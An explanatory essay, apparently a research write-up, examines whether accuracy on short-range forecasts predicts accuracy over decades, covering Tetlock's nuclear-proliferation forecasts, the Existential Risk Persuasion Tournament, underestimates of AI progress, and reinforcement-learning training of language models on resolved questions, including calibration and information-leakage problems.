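Only one of the outcomes, North Korea's 2006 test, came more than about ten years after the forecast. The 13 people in the first group, four of them specialists, made forecasts about it in 1988. The rest of the 25-year success on nuclear weapons is a real achievement, but it consists of foreseeing earlier tests and giving low probabilities to states that never tested.

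There is even less evidence at five years. The only new nuclear power within five years of the forecasts was Pakistan, for which 11 specialists made forecasts in 1997. In an example for decision-makers, Tetlock and colleagues say that anyone who acted whenever a specialist's five-year forecast reached 30% would have caught 82% of new nuclear powers, with a false alarm for 4% of the others. The 82% means that nine of the 11 specialists gave Pakistan at least a 30% chance.

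The statistical tests make the evidence look stronger than it is. They compare the two groups on 126 combinations of country, year and horizon as if each were a separate result, even though Pakistan's 1998 nuclear test counts in five of them.

Easy cases also inflate the AUC, which compares every country that got the bomb with every country that did not. Suppose a list has three future nuclear powers, two difficult suspects and 16 obviously unlikely countries. A forecaster who always ranks the unlikely countries last, but is only slightly better than guessing at telling the future powers from the suspects (an AUC of 0.6), gets an overall AUC of about 0.96. High AUCs like those for nuclear weapons are therefore possible even if no forecaster could tell Pakistan from Iran.

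The countries most suspected of seeking nuclear weapons were already well known in 1988 and 1997. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) surveyed six decades of published forecasts and American intelligence estimates, and found that every country that eventually got the bomb had been on the lists of suspects. Forecasters' mistakes were mostly expecting too many nuclear powers and getting the timing wrong. Five days before the first Soviet test in August 1949, an American intelligence report still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. India's nuclear ambitions were well known, but almost nobody expected the 1998 tests when they came. Timing errors like these matter less for a question with a 25-year deadline, since a test in 1998 counts the same as one in 2010.

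Tetlock and colleagues reply that specialists still outperformed generalists when the comparison covered only the difficult cases. One version of that comparison includes only the three countries that acquired nuclear weapons, so anyone who gives high probabilities to everything would do well on it. Adding Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya makes the test fairer, and the specialists still did better. They also did better on the five countries in the table above. Easy questions therefore explain much of the very high AUC, but not the gap between specialists and generalists.

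The rushed design is a smaller concern. Most forecasters finished the nuclear questions in about an hour, or roughly a minute per forecast. Everyone worked under the same time pressure, so it does not explain why one group did better. Both groups might have improved with more time.

### What if Iran had built the bomb?

Since history happens only once, a group of forecasters can get a good score through luck. Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts with some outcomes changed to see how much this mattered. They thought Iran was the only country whose nuclear status could quite plausibly have turned out differently.

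They measured the specialists' lead by dividing the average gap in Brier scores by the standard deviation of the gaps. With the real outcomes, the lead was 0.40. When they counted Iran as a nuclear power from 2008, it rose slightly to 0.43, because specialists had given Iran a higher probability than generalists had. When they also counted Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya as nuclear powers, everyone's scores became much worse, but the specialists' lead only fell to 0.36. In the later reply, Tetlock and colleagues say that a chain reaction across the Arab world and beyond would have quickly eliminated the lead. The chain reaction would have had to spread well beyond those four countries to do so.

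Iran remains a borderline case. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. An Iranian test now would not change the scores, because the 25-year deadline passed in 2022.

The results for forecasts of nuclear war are much less robust. The proliferation specialists scored better on these because they gave lower probabilities and no war occurred. If one had broken out by 2007, their average Brier score over 10 and 25 years would have been worse than the generalists', at 0.85 against 0.73. Whichever group gives a catastrophe a lower probability will score better until one happens, and 25 years without a war are weak evidence that the lower probability was right.

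### What it means for transfer

The study provides some evidence that the same people can outperform others at both short and long range, but less than the scores suggest. Every 25-year question includes the first five years, so a forecaster who predicted Pakistan's 1998 nuclear test gets credit for it at all three horizons. The specialists' lead was also a group result, so it doesn't show that the individuals who did best at five years also did best at 25.

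The study provides no direct evidence about training, because nobody practised on short-range questions or received scores before making the long-range forecasts. The nuclear specialists' advantage seems to have come from years of studying why states build nuclear weapons, and those reasons still applied decades later. The border specialists had also written about their subject, yet they had no advantage even at five years. Short-range practice will probably help at 25 years only if it teaches forecasters about causes that last that long.

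Tetlock and colleagues suggest a follow-up tournament from 2024 to 2049, in which researchers would try to turn generalists into "instant experts" with a checklist. The checklist would include questions such as whether a state has the means to build a bomb, and whether its leaders think the benefits outweigh the sanctions. Tetlock and colleagues expect it to help more with forecasts about nuclear weapons than with forecasts about borders. The experiment would show whether a short lesson about causes improves long-range forecasts. To test transfer as well, the organisers would need another group of generalists, chosen at random, who spent a year answering short-range questions about the same countries and seeing their scores.

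## Are people who forecast well over months more reliable about decades?

Over months, some people reliably forecast better than others. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) covers more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made on 199 events over two years, and those who did well early tended to keep doing well. Each year the Good Judgment Project named the top 2% of its forecasters superforecasters and put them in teams together. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that superforecasters stayed highly accurate year after year. If luck had put them at the top, most would have slipped back towards the average. Working in elite teams probably helped them, so individual talent may not explain all of their accuracy.

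Nobody has scored a large group of people on forecasts over both a few months and several decades. The closest thing so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) describes the design. The institute recruited 169 people, who were either superforecasters or experts on nuclear war, pandemics, AI or other threats to humanity. Participants answered up to 172 questions, some due within about two years and others reaching to 2030, 2050 or 2100, and earned money for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

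The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 1%. The superforecasters' track record is a reason to prefer their estimate only if accuracy on questions about the next few months predicts accuracy on questions about 2100.

### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. They concerned AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The institute calls them short-run questions, though some forecasts were made nearly three years ahead, well beyond the horizons on which superforecasters had earned their title.

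The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports almost identical accuracy scores for superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical member of the most accurate group would rank at about the 57th percentile of the least accurate group.

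Both groups scored far higher than a sample of educated members of the public, who were 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would be about the 3rd percentile of participants.

However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple baselines, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or slow-moving quantities that kept to their trends. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change baseline, but it did not beat the trend baseline.

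At horizons of up to three years, superforecasters had no measurable lead over people who knew the subject. The tournament did not include ordinary forecasters, so we can't tell from it whether superforecasters still had a lead over them.

### Accuracy and beliefs about 2100

The institute also sorted participants into quarters by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared what each quarter believed about 2100. The most accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried than the others. The correlations between accuracy and the long-term risk forecasts were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

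The institute's result compares forecasters' short-range accuracy with their beliefs about 2100, not with their accuracy about 2100. Suppose the best possible forecast of some risk is 5%. Two forecasters with good short-range records say 4% and 6%, and two with poor records say 1% and 9%. Both pairs average 5%, so short-range accuracy has no correlation with belief, but the first pair are each off by one point and the second pair by four. The institute could therefore have found the same result even if good short-range forecasters were much more reliable about 2100.

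The reverse is also possible. If the best forecasters had all said 1%, that would have shown only that they agreed with each other.

A real link between skill and belief could have gone unnoticed. Suppose that more skilled people see less risk, with a correlation of 0.4 between the two, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Suppose also that true skill, the average Brier score a person would get over endless questions, has a standard deviation of 0.02 across people. Luck affects the score on any single question far more, with a standard deviation of 0.20.

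Averaging over 38 unrelated questions reduces the standard deviation due to luck from 0.20 to about 0.032 (0.20/√38). That is still larger than the standard deviation of skill, 0.02, so skill accounts for only 28% of the variance in measured scores (0.02²/(0.02² + 0.032²)). Researchers would then measure a true correlation of 0.4 as about 0.21 (0.4 × √0.28).

The tournament admitted only superforecasters and experts, which made the correlation even harder to detect. If that halved the spread of true skill to 0.01, skill could explain less of the disagreement about risk, and the true correlation would fall to about 0.21. Luck would then reduce the observed correlation to 0.06. The table gives some other combinations.

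| Spread of true skill | Number of unrelated questions | Correlation researchers would see |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 400 | 0.36 |
| 0.02 | 38 | 0.21 |
| 0.02 | 10 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 38 | 0.06 |

With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so the last two would not be significant. The row with ten questions matters because the 38 real questions were related. Several depended on the pace of AI progress, for instance, and anyone who misjudged it would have done badly on all of them. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, which draws on a later tournament, also found that past performance is a good guide to future accuracy only once enough questions have resolved.

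The tournament's short-run questions may also have been poorly suited to showing who is right about long-run risk from AI. According to the tournament's report, the participants most worried about AI and those least worried agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-run indicators. If both groups make similar forecasts for 2024, they will get similar scores, whichever is right about 2100.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suspect that people also think differently when nobody will check their answers for a long time. Four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. Participants who strongly believed in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be. Karger and colleagues take this as a sign that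 people look for evidence that confirms their views as an embarrassing score becomes less of a threat.

If they are right, good habits learned from short-range scoring may lapse on long-range questions, where they are needed. But extreme long-range forecasts could also be sincere. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous only after it can do most human work has no reason to forecast anything unusual for the first two years.

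### The miss on AI progress

The two groups had similar overall scores but differed greatly on AI. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the actual results on four tests of AI ability.

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
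| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and superforecasters were further off on every test. The same improvements in language models lay behind all four results, so it is fairer to count them as one large error than as four. Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives odds of about 1 in 32,000, but that calculation assumes the tests were unrelated.

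In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The comparison included forecasts by Todd, a writer on AI, which were more bullish than most.

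| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
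| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Scoring forecasts before their deadline makes people look too cautious, because a rising figure can prove a forecast too low months early, but a forecast can't be proved too high until the deadline. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high. But early scoring can't explain a miss as large as the one on FrontierMath, and the tournament's questions about benchmark scores had fixed dates.

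Experts made a worse mistake about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%.

This is one of the few long-range forecasts about AI that have already resolved, and it did so only because the event came so early. Forecasts that AI would reach some milestone in 2040 can't be scored for many more years if they turn out to be right or too optimistic.

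### A habit of caution, or one odd subject?

Superforecasters may have misjudged AI because they tend to expect little to change. This tendency would help them in tournaments, since most things do not change much in six months. Over decades it could lead to large errors, which would be hard to predict from their short-range scores.

The other reading is that AI is an unusual subject and a poor basis for generalising. Todd's self-reported errors give this some support. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast halfway between that trend and the slower one before it. This is usually a sensible way to treat a recent acceleration, but this time the faster trend continued. Todd also did not appreciate that, early in a benchmark's life, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

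Both groups expected too much change on the climate questions, which complicates the first reading. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

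Simply predicting no change would not produce errors like these. But superforecasters expected less progress than experts on both subjects, which hurt their accuracy on AI and helped it on climate technology. They may tend to be more cautious than experts, even if they don't always expect too little progress. Two subjects are too few to tell, particularly since the institute chose them for their importance and not to represent technology in general.

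On at least one AI question, the order was reversed. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that superforecasters' median date for AI beating top human forecasters on ForecastBench was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and has an interest in their reputation, but the figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute. Superforecasters are themselves the experts on forecasting, so perhaps knowledge of a field matters more than any general caution.

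Todd also scores a cautious forecast as correct. Most forecasters said that AI would not have large effects on economic growth or employment by now, and it has not.

Superforecasters and experts disagree most about AI in their forecasts for 2100, and AI is also the subject on which superforecasters did worst in the short run. Their overall record is therefore a poor reason to prefer their lower estimate of the risk from AI. The experts' better short-run record on AI is not a strong reason to prefer their higher estimate either. They gave more weight to fast progress on benchmarks, but none of the 38 questions tested the several further steps between that progress and human extinction.

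### Do good forecasters notice how long a question runs?

A forecaster who ignores the length of the time window will do badly on distant questions, however well they understand the subject. In early 2012, with Syria in civil war, someone might have found the arguments for and against the fall of Bashar al-Assad's regime about equal and said 50%. That answer can't be right both for the regime falling within a day and for it falling within two years.

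The Good Judgment Project tested whether forecasters adjust for the length of the time window by asking separate groups about different periods. Ordinary forecasters gave Assad's regime a 40% chance of falling within three months and a 41% chance within six. Superforecasters gave it 15% and 24%. At a constant hazard rate, 15% over three months compounds to 28% over six, so the superforecasters were close to consistent even though none of them saw both versions of the question. The ordinary forecasters' 40% would compound to 64%. This was an extreme case, and on other questions ordinary forecasters adjusted for the time window, but too little.

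Superforecasters therefore have at least one skill that long-range forecasting needs. But adjusting a probability when a three-month window doubles is much easier than adjusting it when a one-year window becomes a century. Even a sensible adjustment will give an inaccurate forecast if the forecaster starts with the wrong yearly risk.

It is less clear where the skill comes from. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) lists sensitivity to time among the skills that superforecasters "acquired". The Assad comparison can't confirm this, because the project chose superforecasters for their accuracy, and people who already paid attention to time windows would have been more likely to qualify. A proper test would have compared trained and untrained forecasters on questions with different windows. Mellers and colleagues describe training on reference classes,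 averaging, decision trees and common biases, but don't mention any on how probabilities should grow over time.

Superforecasters' general reasoning also seems good. Mellers and colleagues gave them laboratory tasks that involved no forecasting, such as working out the chance that a patient with a positive test has cancer, or choosing the more informative of two medical tests. Superforecasters did as well as or better than less accurate forecasters and undergraduates. This kind of reasoning should help at any horizon. But superforecasters were also more intelligent than the average forecaster, and the forecasters in the comparison group had worked alone and without training, so the result is only weak evidence of what superforecasters had learned from practice.

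### What training did

The effect of training on short-range accuracy is much better established, because the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned people to take or skip a course of no more than an hour. In each of four yearly tournaments between 2011 and 2015, trained forecasters had better Brier scores than untrained ones, by about 10% in the first year, 12% in the second, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth. They were ahead at both the start and the end of each season, which lasted around nine months.

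Training also made people less overconfident, and training and teamwork together reduced overconfidence to 1% (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2016). This seems among the course's benefits most likely to carry over to distant questions, because overconfidence makes forecasts worse at any horizon.

In the fourth year, trained forecasters reported which principles from the course they had used. Forecasts based on comparison classes, meaning how often similar events had happened before, were more accurate than others, but forecasts based on the political lessons about key players and institutions were not. Forecasters chose when to use each principle, so these are only correlations. They also don't show what would improve forecasts 25 years ahead, where specialists' knowledge of a subject has sometimes helped.

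Even at short range, there is weaker evidence that people learn from practice and scores than from instruction such as the course. Forecasters who returned after a year of the tournament did not score significantly better than newcomers who had received the same training. People who updated their forecasts on a question more often were more accurate, but this may be because they were more diligent. Average scores improved over each season, but they would have improved anyway as deadlines approached and the answers became clearer.

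The returning forecasters chose to come back, so comparing them with newcomers isn't a clean experiment. Still, a year of monthly questions did not clearly improve forecasts about the following year, which is a reason to doubt that it would improve forecasts about 2050. All of the training results also come from questions that resolved within months. Nobody gave the trained and untrained groups ten-year questions, which would have been easy to add in 2011 and would have resolved by now.

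### The questions that resolve in 2030

The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030, about eight years after the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute can then compare the same people's accuracy at two horizons and check whether those who did well over eight years hold different views about 2100.

Some of the questions return to topics from the first 38. Forecasters predicted the cost of hydrogen, the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air and the share of electricity from sun and wind, so it will become clear whether climate technology was merely late. Other questions concern global temperature, the use of nuclear weapons and the number of international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths. Superforecasters and experts both expected about two such emergencies by 2030. Another question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that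 artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

The two horizons overlap, as they did in Tetlock's nuclear forecasts, because the price of hydrogen in 2030 depends partly on the price in 2024. The most informative cases will be those where the trend changed direction between those years. The institute plans a further comparison in 2050, the first at long range. Neither comparison can show whether practice helps, because the tournament did not give practice to a randomly chosen half of its participants.

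## How are language models trained on questions that have already resolved?

A language model has a knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends. If a model's cutoff is April 2025, its training text doesn't include the result of a July 2025 election. Once the election is over, developers can ask the model to forecast the winner and score the answer immediately. People can't practise this way on recent events whose outcomes they already know.

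### The training loop

Outcome-based reinforcement learning repeats four steps over thousands of questions:

1. The developers take a question that resolved after the model's cutoff, choose an earlier forecast date, and give the model the question along with news from before that date.
2. The model answers several times. Each answer contains some reasoning and ends in a probability. The answers differ because the model picks its words partly at random.
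3. A scoring rule turns each probability and the outcome into a reward.
4. The training program adjusts the model so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the question is whether a central bank will cut interest rates by 30 June, and the model gives four answers of 90%, 70%, 60% and 20%. The reward is the negative Brier score, so the best possible reward is zero.

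| Forecast | Reward if rates fall | Compared with the average | Reward if they don't | Compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.01 | +0.215 | −0.81 | −0.385 |
| 70% | −0.09 | +0.135 | −0.49 | −0.065 |
| 60% | −0.16 | +0.065 | −0.36 | +0.065 |
| 20% | −0.64 | −0.415 | −0.04 | +0.385 |

If the bank cuts rates, training makes the reasoning behind the 90% answer more likely and the reasoning behind the 20% answer much less likely. This may be a mistake, because the true chance could have been 70%, in which case the 90% answer was lucky. Over many questions, the luck averages out. If 70% of similar questions resolve "yes", the 70% answer does best, scoring 0.075 better than the group's average, compared with 0.065 for the 60% answer and 0.035 for the 90% answer.

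Many developers use an algorithm called GRPO for the last step. The original version also divides each difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can make a forecaster overconfident. For example, a model might say 80%, 85%, 90% and 95% equally often about events that happen 85% of the time. The rewards for these four answers differ by less than 0.04 when the event happens, but range from −0.64 to −0.90 when it doesn't. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore shrinks the large penalties for overconfidence much more than the small gains from it. Training would pull this model towards 97.5% instead of 85%, according to a formula that *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives for large groups of answers.

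Turtel and colleagues saw this problem in a model they trained with the division. It put 39% of its forecasts in the top or bottom tenth of the probability scale, compared with 8% without the division, and it gave a probability of exactly zero to Donald Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event. Most later projects leave the division out.

### Three systems and their results

Turtel and colleagues trained their 2025 system on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet money on events. For each question, they picked a random forecast date between its opening and its scheduled close, and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model saw the questions in date order, and only once each because repeated passes led it to memorize the outcomes.

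The best version trained on these questions had a Brier score of 0.199 on 1,265 later questions, compared with 0.215 before training. Adding 100,000 training questions written by a language model, and averaging seven forecasts per question, improved the score to 0.190. This was better than the 0.202 of OpenAI's much larger o1 model but worse than the 0.151 of market prices. Training and averaging together closed about two-fifths of the original gap to the market. The paper doesn't state the questions' horizons, but its examples are about events on particular days in February 2025, such as whether Apple would launch a phone on the 19th.

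In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,120 questions that a language model had generated, with horizons from "days to several weeks". The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, which penalizes confident mistakes more severely than the Brier score does. They tested the model on 500 more generated questions and on 293 that people had written for Metaculus.

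| Brier score (lower is better) | Before training | After training | Untrained model seven times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus questions | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.211 |
| Generated questions | 0.243 | 0.198 | 0.226 |

These are large gains, though the untrained model was barely better than forecasting 50% every time. Much of the improvement seems to have come from better calibration. On the Metaculus questions, the average gap between the model's probabilities and how often events happened fell from 22 to 10 percentage points. If the gap was similar at all probability levels, miscalibration added about 0.047 to the Brier score before training (0.2175²) and 0.011 afterwards. Better calibration would then account for about half of the total improvement of 0.068, and better discrimination for the rest.

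The third system, OpenForecaster, has to name an outcome itself. Asked who will become prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025, for example, it answers with a name and the probability that the name is right. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had one language model draft roughly 745,000 questions from about 248,000 news articles and another filter them down to 52,183. Filtering mattered because over 40% of the drafts selected in an earlier round contained the answer. According to *Curating the Future*, a later version of the paper, training on unfiltered questions made models worse by teaching them shortcuts.

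Chandak and colleagues first tried a reward based on the Brier score alone. A correct answer given with probability q earned 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one lost q². A model whose best guess has a 10% chance of being right, and which states that probability, earns only 0.01 on average. Answering "Unknown" with a probability of zero earns nothing, which is almost as good, and the model did this about 40% of the time. They then added one point for every correct answer, which raised the average reward for that 10% guess to 0.11. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated probability, so the average reward is still highest when that probability matches the answer's chance of being right. "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

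OpenForecaster was tested on 302 questions from May to August 2025, drawn from news outlets it had not trained on. It had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model about 15 times its size. Training also raised its accuracy, though several larger models were still more accurate.

### Newer systems

In March 2026, the forecasting company Mantic described in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* how it trained GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this happen before this date?" Research agents gathered information for each question beforehand. On a scale where 100 is perfect and always saying 50% earns zero, training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models in the comparison. Without the research and Mantic's forecasting tools, training added only about 3 points.

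With one of those tools, the model describes a curve for when the event will next happen, and Mantic reads the probability off that curve. This could matter for distant questions, because the same curve could give probabilities for 2027 and 2036 that are never lower for later deadlines. But the reward depends only on the curve's value at the date in the question, so training on near dates doesn't test the distant part of the curve.

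Other recent systems gather evidence during training. Ye and colleagues let their AlphaBet model search an archive of dated news, read articles and run calculations before it answers. The model forecasts each event on several dates, and each forecast is scored against the eventual outcome. Because many of the questions have several possible answers, the score adds up the squared errors across answers, so it runs higher than the Brier scores above. Training reduced the score from 0.731 to 0.626 on 230 events from March to May 2026, compared with 0.771 for giving every answer equal probability.

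*FutureWorld* (2026) trained a model on real outcomes over eight consecutive days, and its forecasts generally became more accurate from day to day. Training on such a short cycle favours questions that resolve quickly.

The table shows what is known about the horizons.

| System | Training questions | Horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | 10,000 from Polymarket, plus 100,000 generated | Not stated; test examples concern specific days |
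| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | 5,120 | Days to several weeks |
| OpenForecaster | 52,183 from news, plus about 2,000 from Metaculus | Not stated; news stops a month before resolution |
| Mantic | About 10,000 | Not stated; questions date from August 2024 to December 2025 |
| AlphaBet | 1,028 events | Under seven months in training, under three in testing |

### Why the training questions are short-range

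A training question has to resolve after the model's cutoff and before training starts. For a model with an April 2025 cutoff that begins training in December 2026, that window is 20 months. The longest possible horizon is therefore 20 months, for a forecast made at the start of the window on a question that resolves at the end. Short questions are also far more plentiful, because a one-month question can start in any of the first 19 months, while an 18-month question can start only in the first two.

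Choosing an earlier forecast date does not remove the limit. Developers could give the model a question from 2016 about the world in 2026, but the model's training data already covers most of those ten years, so it would be forecasting at most the last 20 months.

Developers also need later questions for testing, which divides the window further. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the source of AlphaBet's events, required training events to open and close within a nine-month window and test events within a three-month one. If events open evenly over the nine months, about 89% of one-month events will close in time, but only a third of six-month events will. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a guide to training such models, also discards any event that was open on the date separating training from testing. Its sample question is about a football match some 33 hours away.

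Waiting longer would widen the window between a model's training cutoff and the present, but developers would then be training an old model. A ten-year horizon would require a model trained only on data from 2016 or earlier, when today's language models did not exist. Each new model has a later cutoff, so the window starts short again.

Retrieved news shortens the effective horizon further. A model that reads news up to a month before a question resolves is making a one-month forecast, even if the question opened a year before it resolved. Chandak and colleagues cut off the news a month before resolution to prevent leaks, but the question itself can contain later information. According to the background to the Ukraine question, parliament is about to vote on a new prime minister, which nobody would have known a year earlier.

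OpenForecaster and the other models were gradually less accurate on questions that resolved later between May and August 2025, which Chandak and colleagues took as a sign that events further in the future are harder to forecast. But the news stopped a month before resolution for both May and August questions, so the models were not forecasting further beyond the latest news in August, although their general knowledge was older. August also had only 47 questions, half as many as May, and they may have been harder.

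There are two ways to train on questions from outside the window, and both have serious drawbacks. One is to use events from before the cutoff. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models released in April 2025 on share prices from 2011 to 2023. This provides plenty of history, but a model may remember that a company's shares collapsed instead of predicting it. Guo and colleagues therefore tested the models only on forecasts made after the models' release.

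Models can also be trained on questions that have not resolved. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, rewarded a model for matching current prices on Polymarket's 512 busiest questions. The small trained model came closer to market prices than Anthropic's much larger Claude Sonnet 3.5. This method works at any horizon with an active market, but it teaches the model to agree with bettors, whose accuracy over decades is unknown.

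### How leaked information spoils backtests

A backtest scores a model on past events as if they were still in the future, so it is only fair if the model doesn't know what happened. Paleka and colleagues show several ways the model can find out. When they searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology appeared prominently, although it only became world-famous during the pandemic. Even if the pages were old, the search engine ranked them using later information.

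Stated cutoffs are also unreliable. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for a version of GPT-4o. When Paleka and colleagues told the model that its cutoff was November, its output correctly included a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. This may have been a guess, since in October the press was already discussing a visit. A model's release date is a safer limit, but using it shortens the training window further.

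A question's presence in a test can reveal its answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine a visitor from 2035 asking whether humans will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be "yes", because a "no" could not be confirmed until 2040. Paleka and colleagues found the same flaw in a dataset by Halawi and colleagues, where at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early, including one on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036.

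This flaw is especially damaging for long-range training. Most questions of the form "will this happen by 2036?" can resolve early only if the event happens, so training on all the resolved ones would teach a model that events with distant deadlines nearly always happen. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions whose answer would be known by now whatever happened. That is sound advice, but it removes nearly every question with a distant deadline.

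Training can also leak information about the test period. Mantic's training questions run to December 2025, but its test questions come from the second quarter of that year. The model may have learned from autumn questions, or from the research attached to them, how some events in the spring turned out. The test questions were not in the training data, but some of the 7-point gain could still come from hindsight. *Future-as-Label* has a smaller version of the problem. Its last training forecasts date from 30 January 2025 and its tests begin on 1 February, so some training questions probably resolved during the test period. In the 2025 study, Turtel and colleagues avoided this by starting the test only after every training question had resolved.

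Training in date order keeps a model from learning about later events before it predicts earlier ones, but Paleka and colleagues warn that it "only teaches the model to predict on shorter time horizons". By the time the model reaches a question about September, it has already learned what happened in August, so what should have been a five-month forecast becomes a forecast of a few weeks. The effect may be small in practice, since Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between date order and random order.

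### Does the skill carry over to other subjects?

Good evidence suggests that these gains extend beyond the training questions. The *Future-as-Label* model was trained only on generated questions but improved even more on questions written by people. OpenForecaster's calibration also improved on three tests that involve no forecasting: SimpleQA, which covers obscure facts, and MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, which contain difficult exam questions. Forecasting training seems to have improved how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy in general.

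Forecasting skill does not always transfer between kinds of question, even at similar horizons. Chandak and colleagues trained one copy of a model only on yes-or-no questions and another only on questions that ask for a name or place. The copy trained on yes-or-no questions improved very little on the other kind, and the copy trained on names and places did not improve on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. They trained their final model on both kinds.

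How evidence is gathered also matters. Ye and colleagues used OpenForecaster's method to train AlphaBet's underlying model. The model's Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on one test but worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on the other. They suggest that the method works less well here because it trains on articles chosen in advance. After this training, the model made about a third fewer searches and other tool calls.

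None of this shows that calibration transfers from short horizons to long ones. An exam question already has an answer, so a calibrated model only needs to judge how likely it is to know that answer. A forecaster also has to judge how much the world could change before the deadline. A model could be perfectly calibrated on chemistry questions and still give too little weight to the length of a forecasting period, as ordinary forecasters did with Assad's regime. Even a model that is well calibrated on forecasts a few weeks ahead may be far too confident when forecasting ten years ahead.

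### Training on near questions and testing on distant ones

The direct test would train a model only on questions that resolve soon, then compare its accuracy on questions that resolve later with that of a copy without this training. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment with a language model that forecasts real events. Two recent studies report results by horizon, but both used the same range of horizons for training and testing.

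Ye and colleagues compared AlphaBet with a version trained on only one forecast date per event. Training on several dates helped most when the forecast was made further ahead of the outcome.

| Time left before the outcome | Extra improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Under 3 days | 0.017 |
| 3–7 days | 0.035 |
| 7–14 days | 0.051 |
| Over 14 days | 0.072 |

This is encouraging, but the longest test horizon was under three months, and the training data included forecasts more than two weeks ahead. Early forecasts also tend to have larger errors, which leaves more room for improvement. The full version trained on nearly four times as many combinations of event and date, so greater variety may explain part of its advantage.

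The stock-price study provides evidence for the opposite conclusion. Guo and colleagues trained models on horizons from one to 126 trading days (about six months). Their score ranges from 0 to 100 and is higher when a model predicts the direction of a price change correctly and comes close to its size.

| Model | 1–10 trading days | 21–126 trading days |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller trained model | 49.3 | 43.7 |
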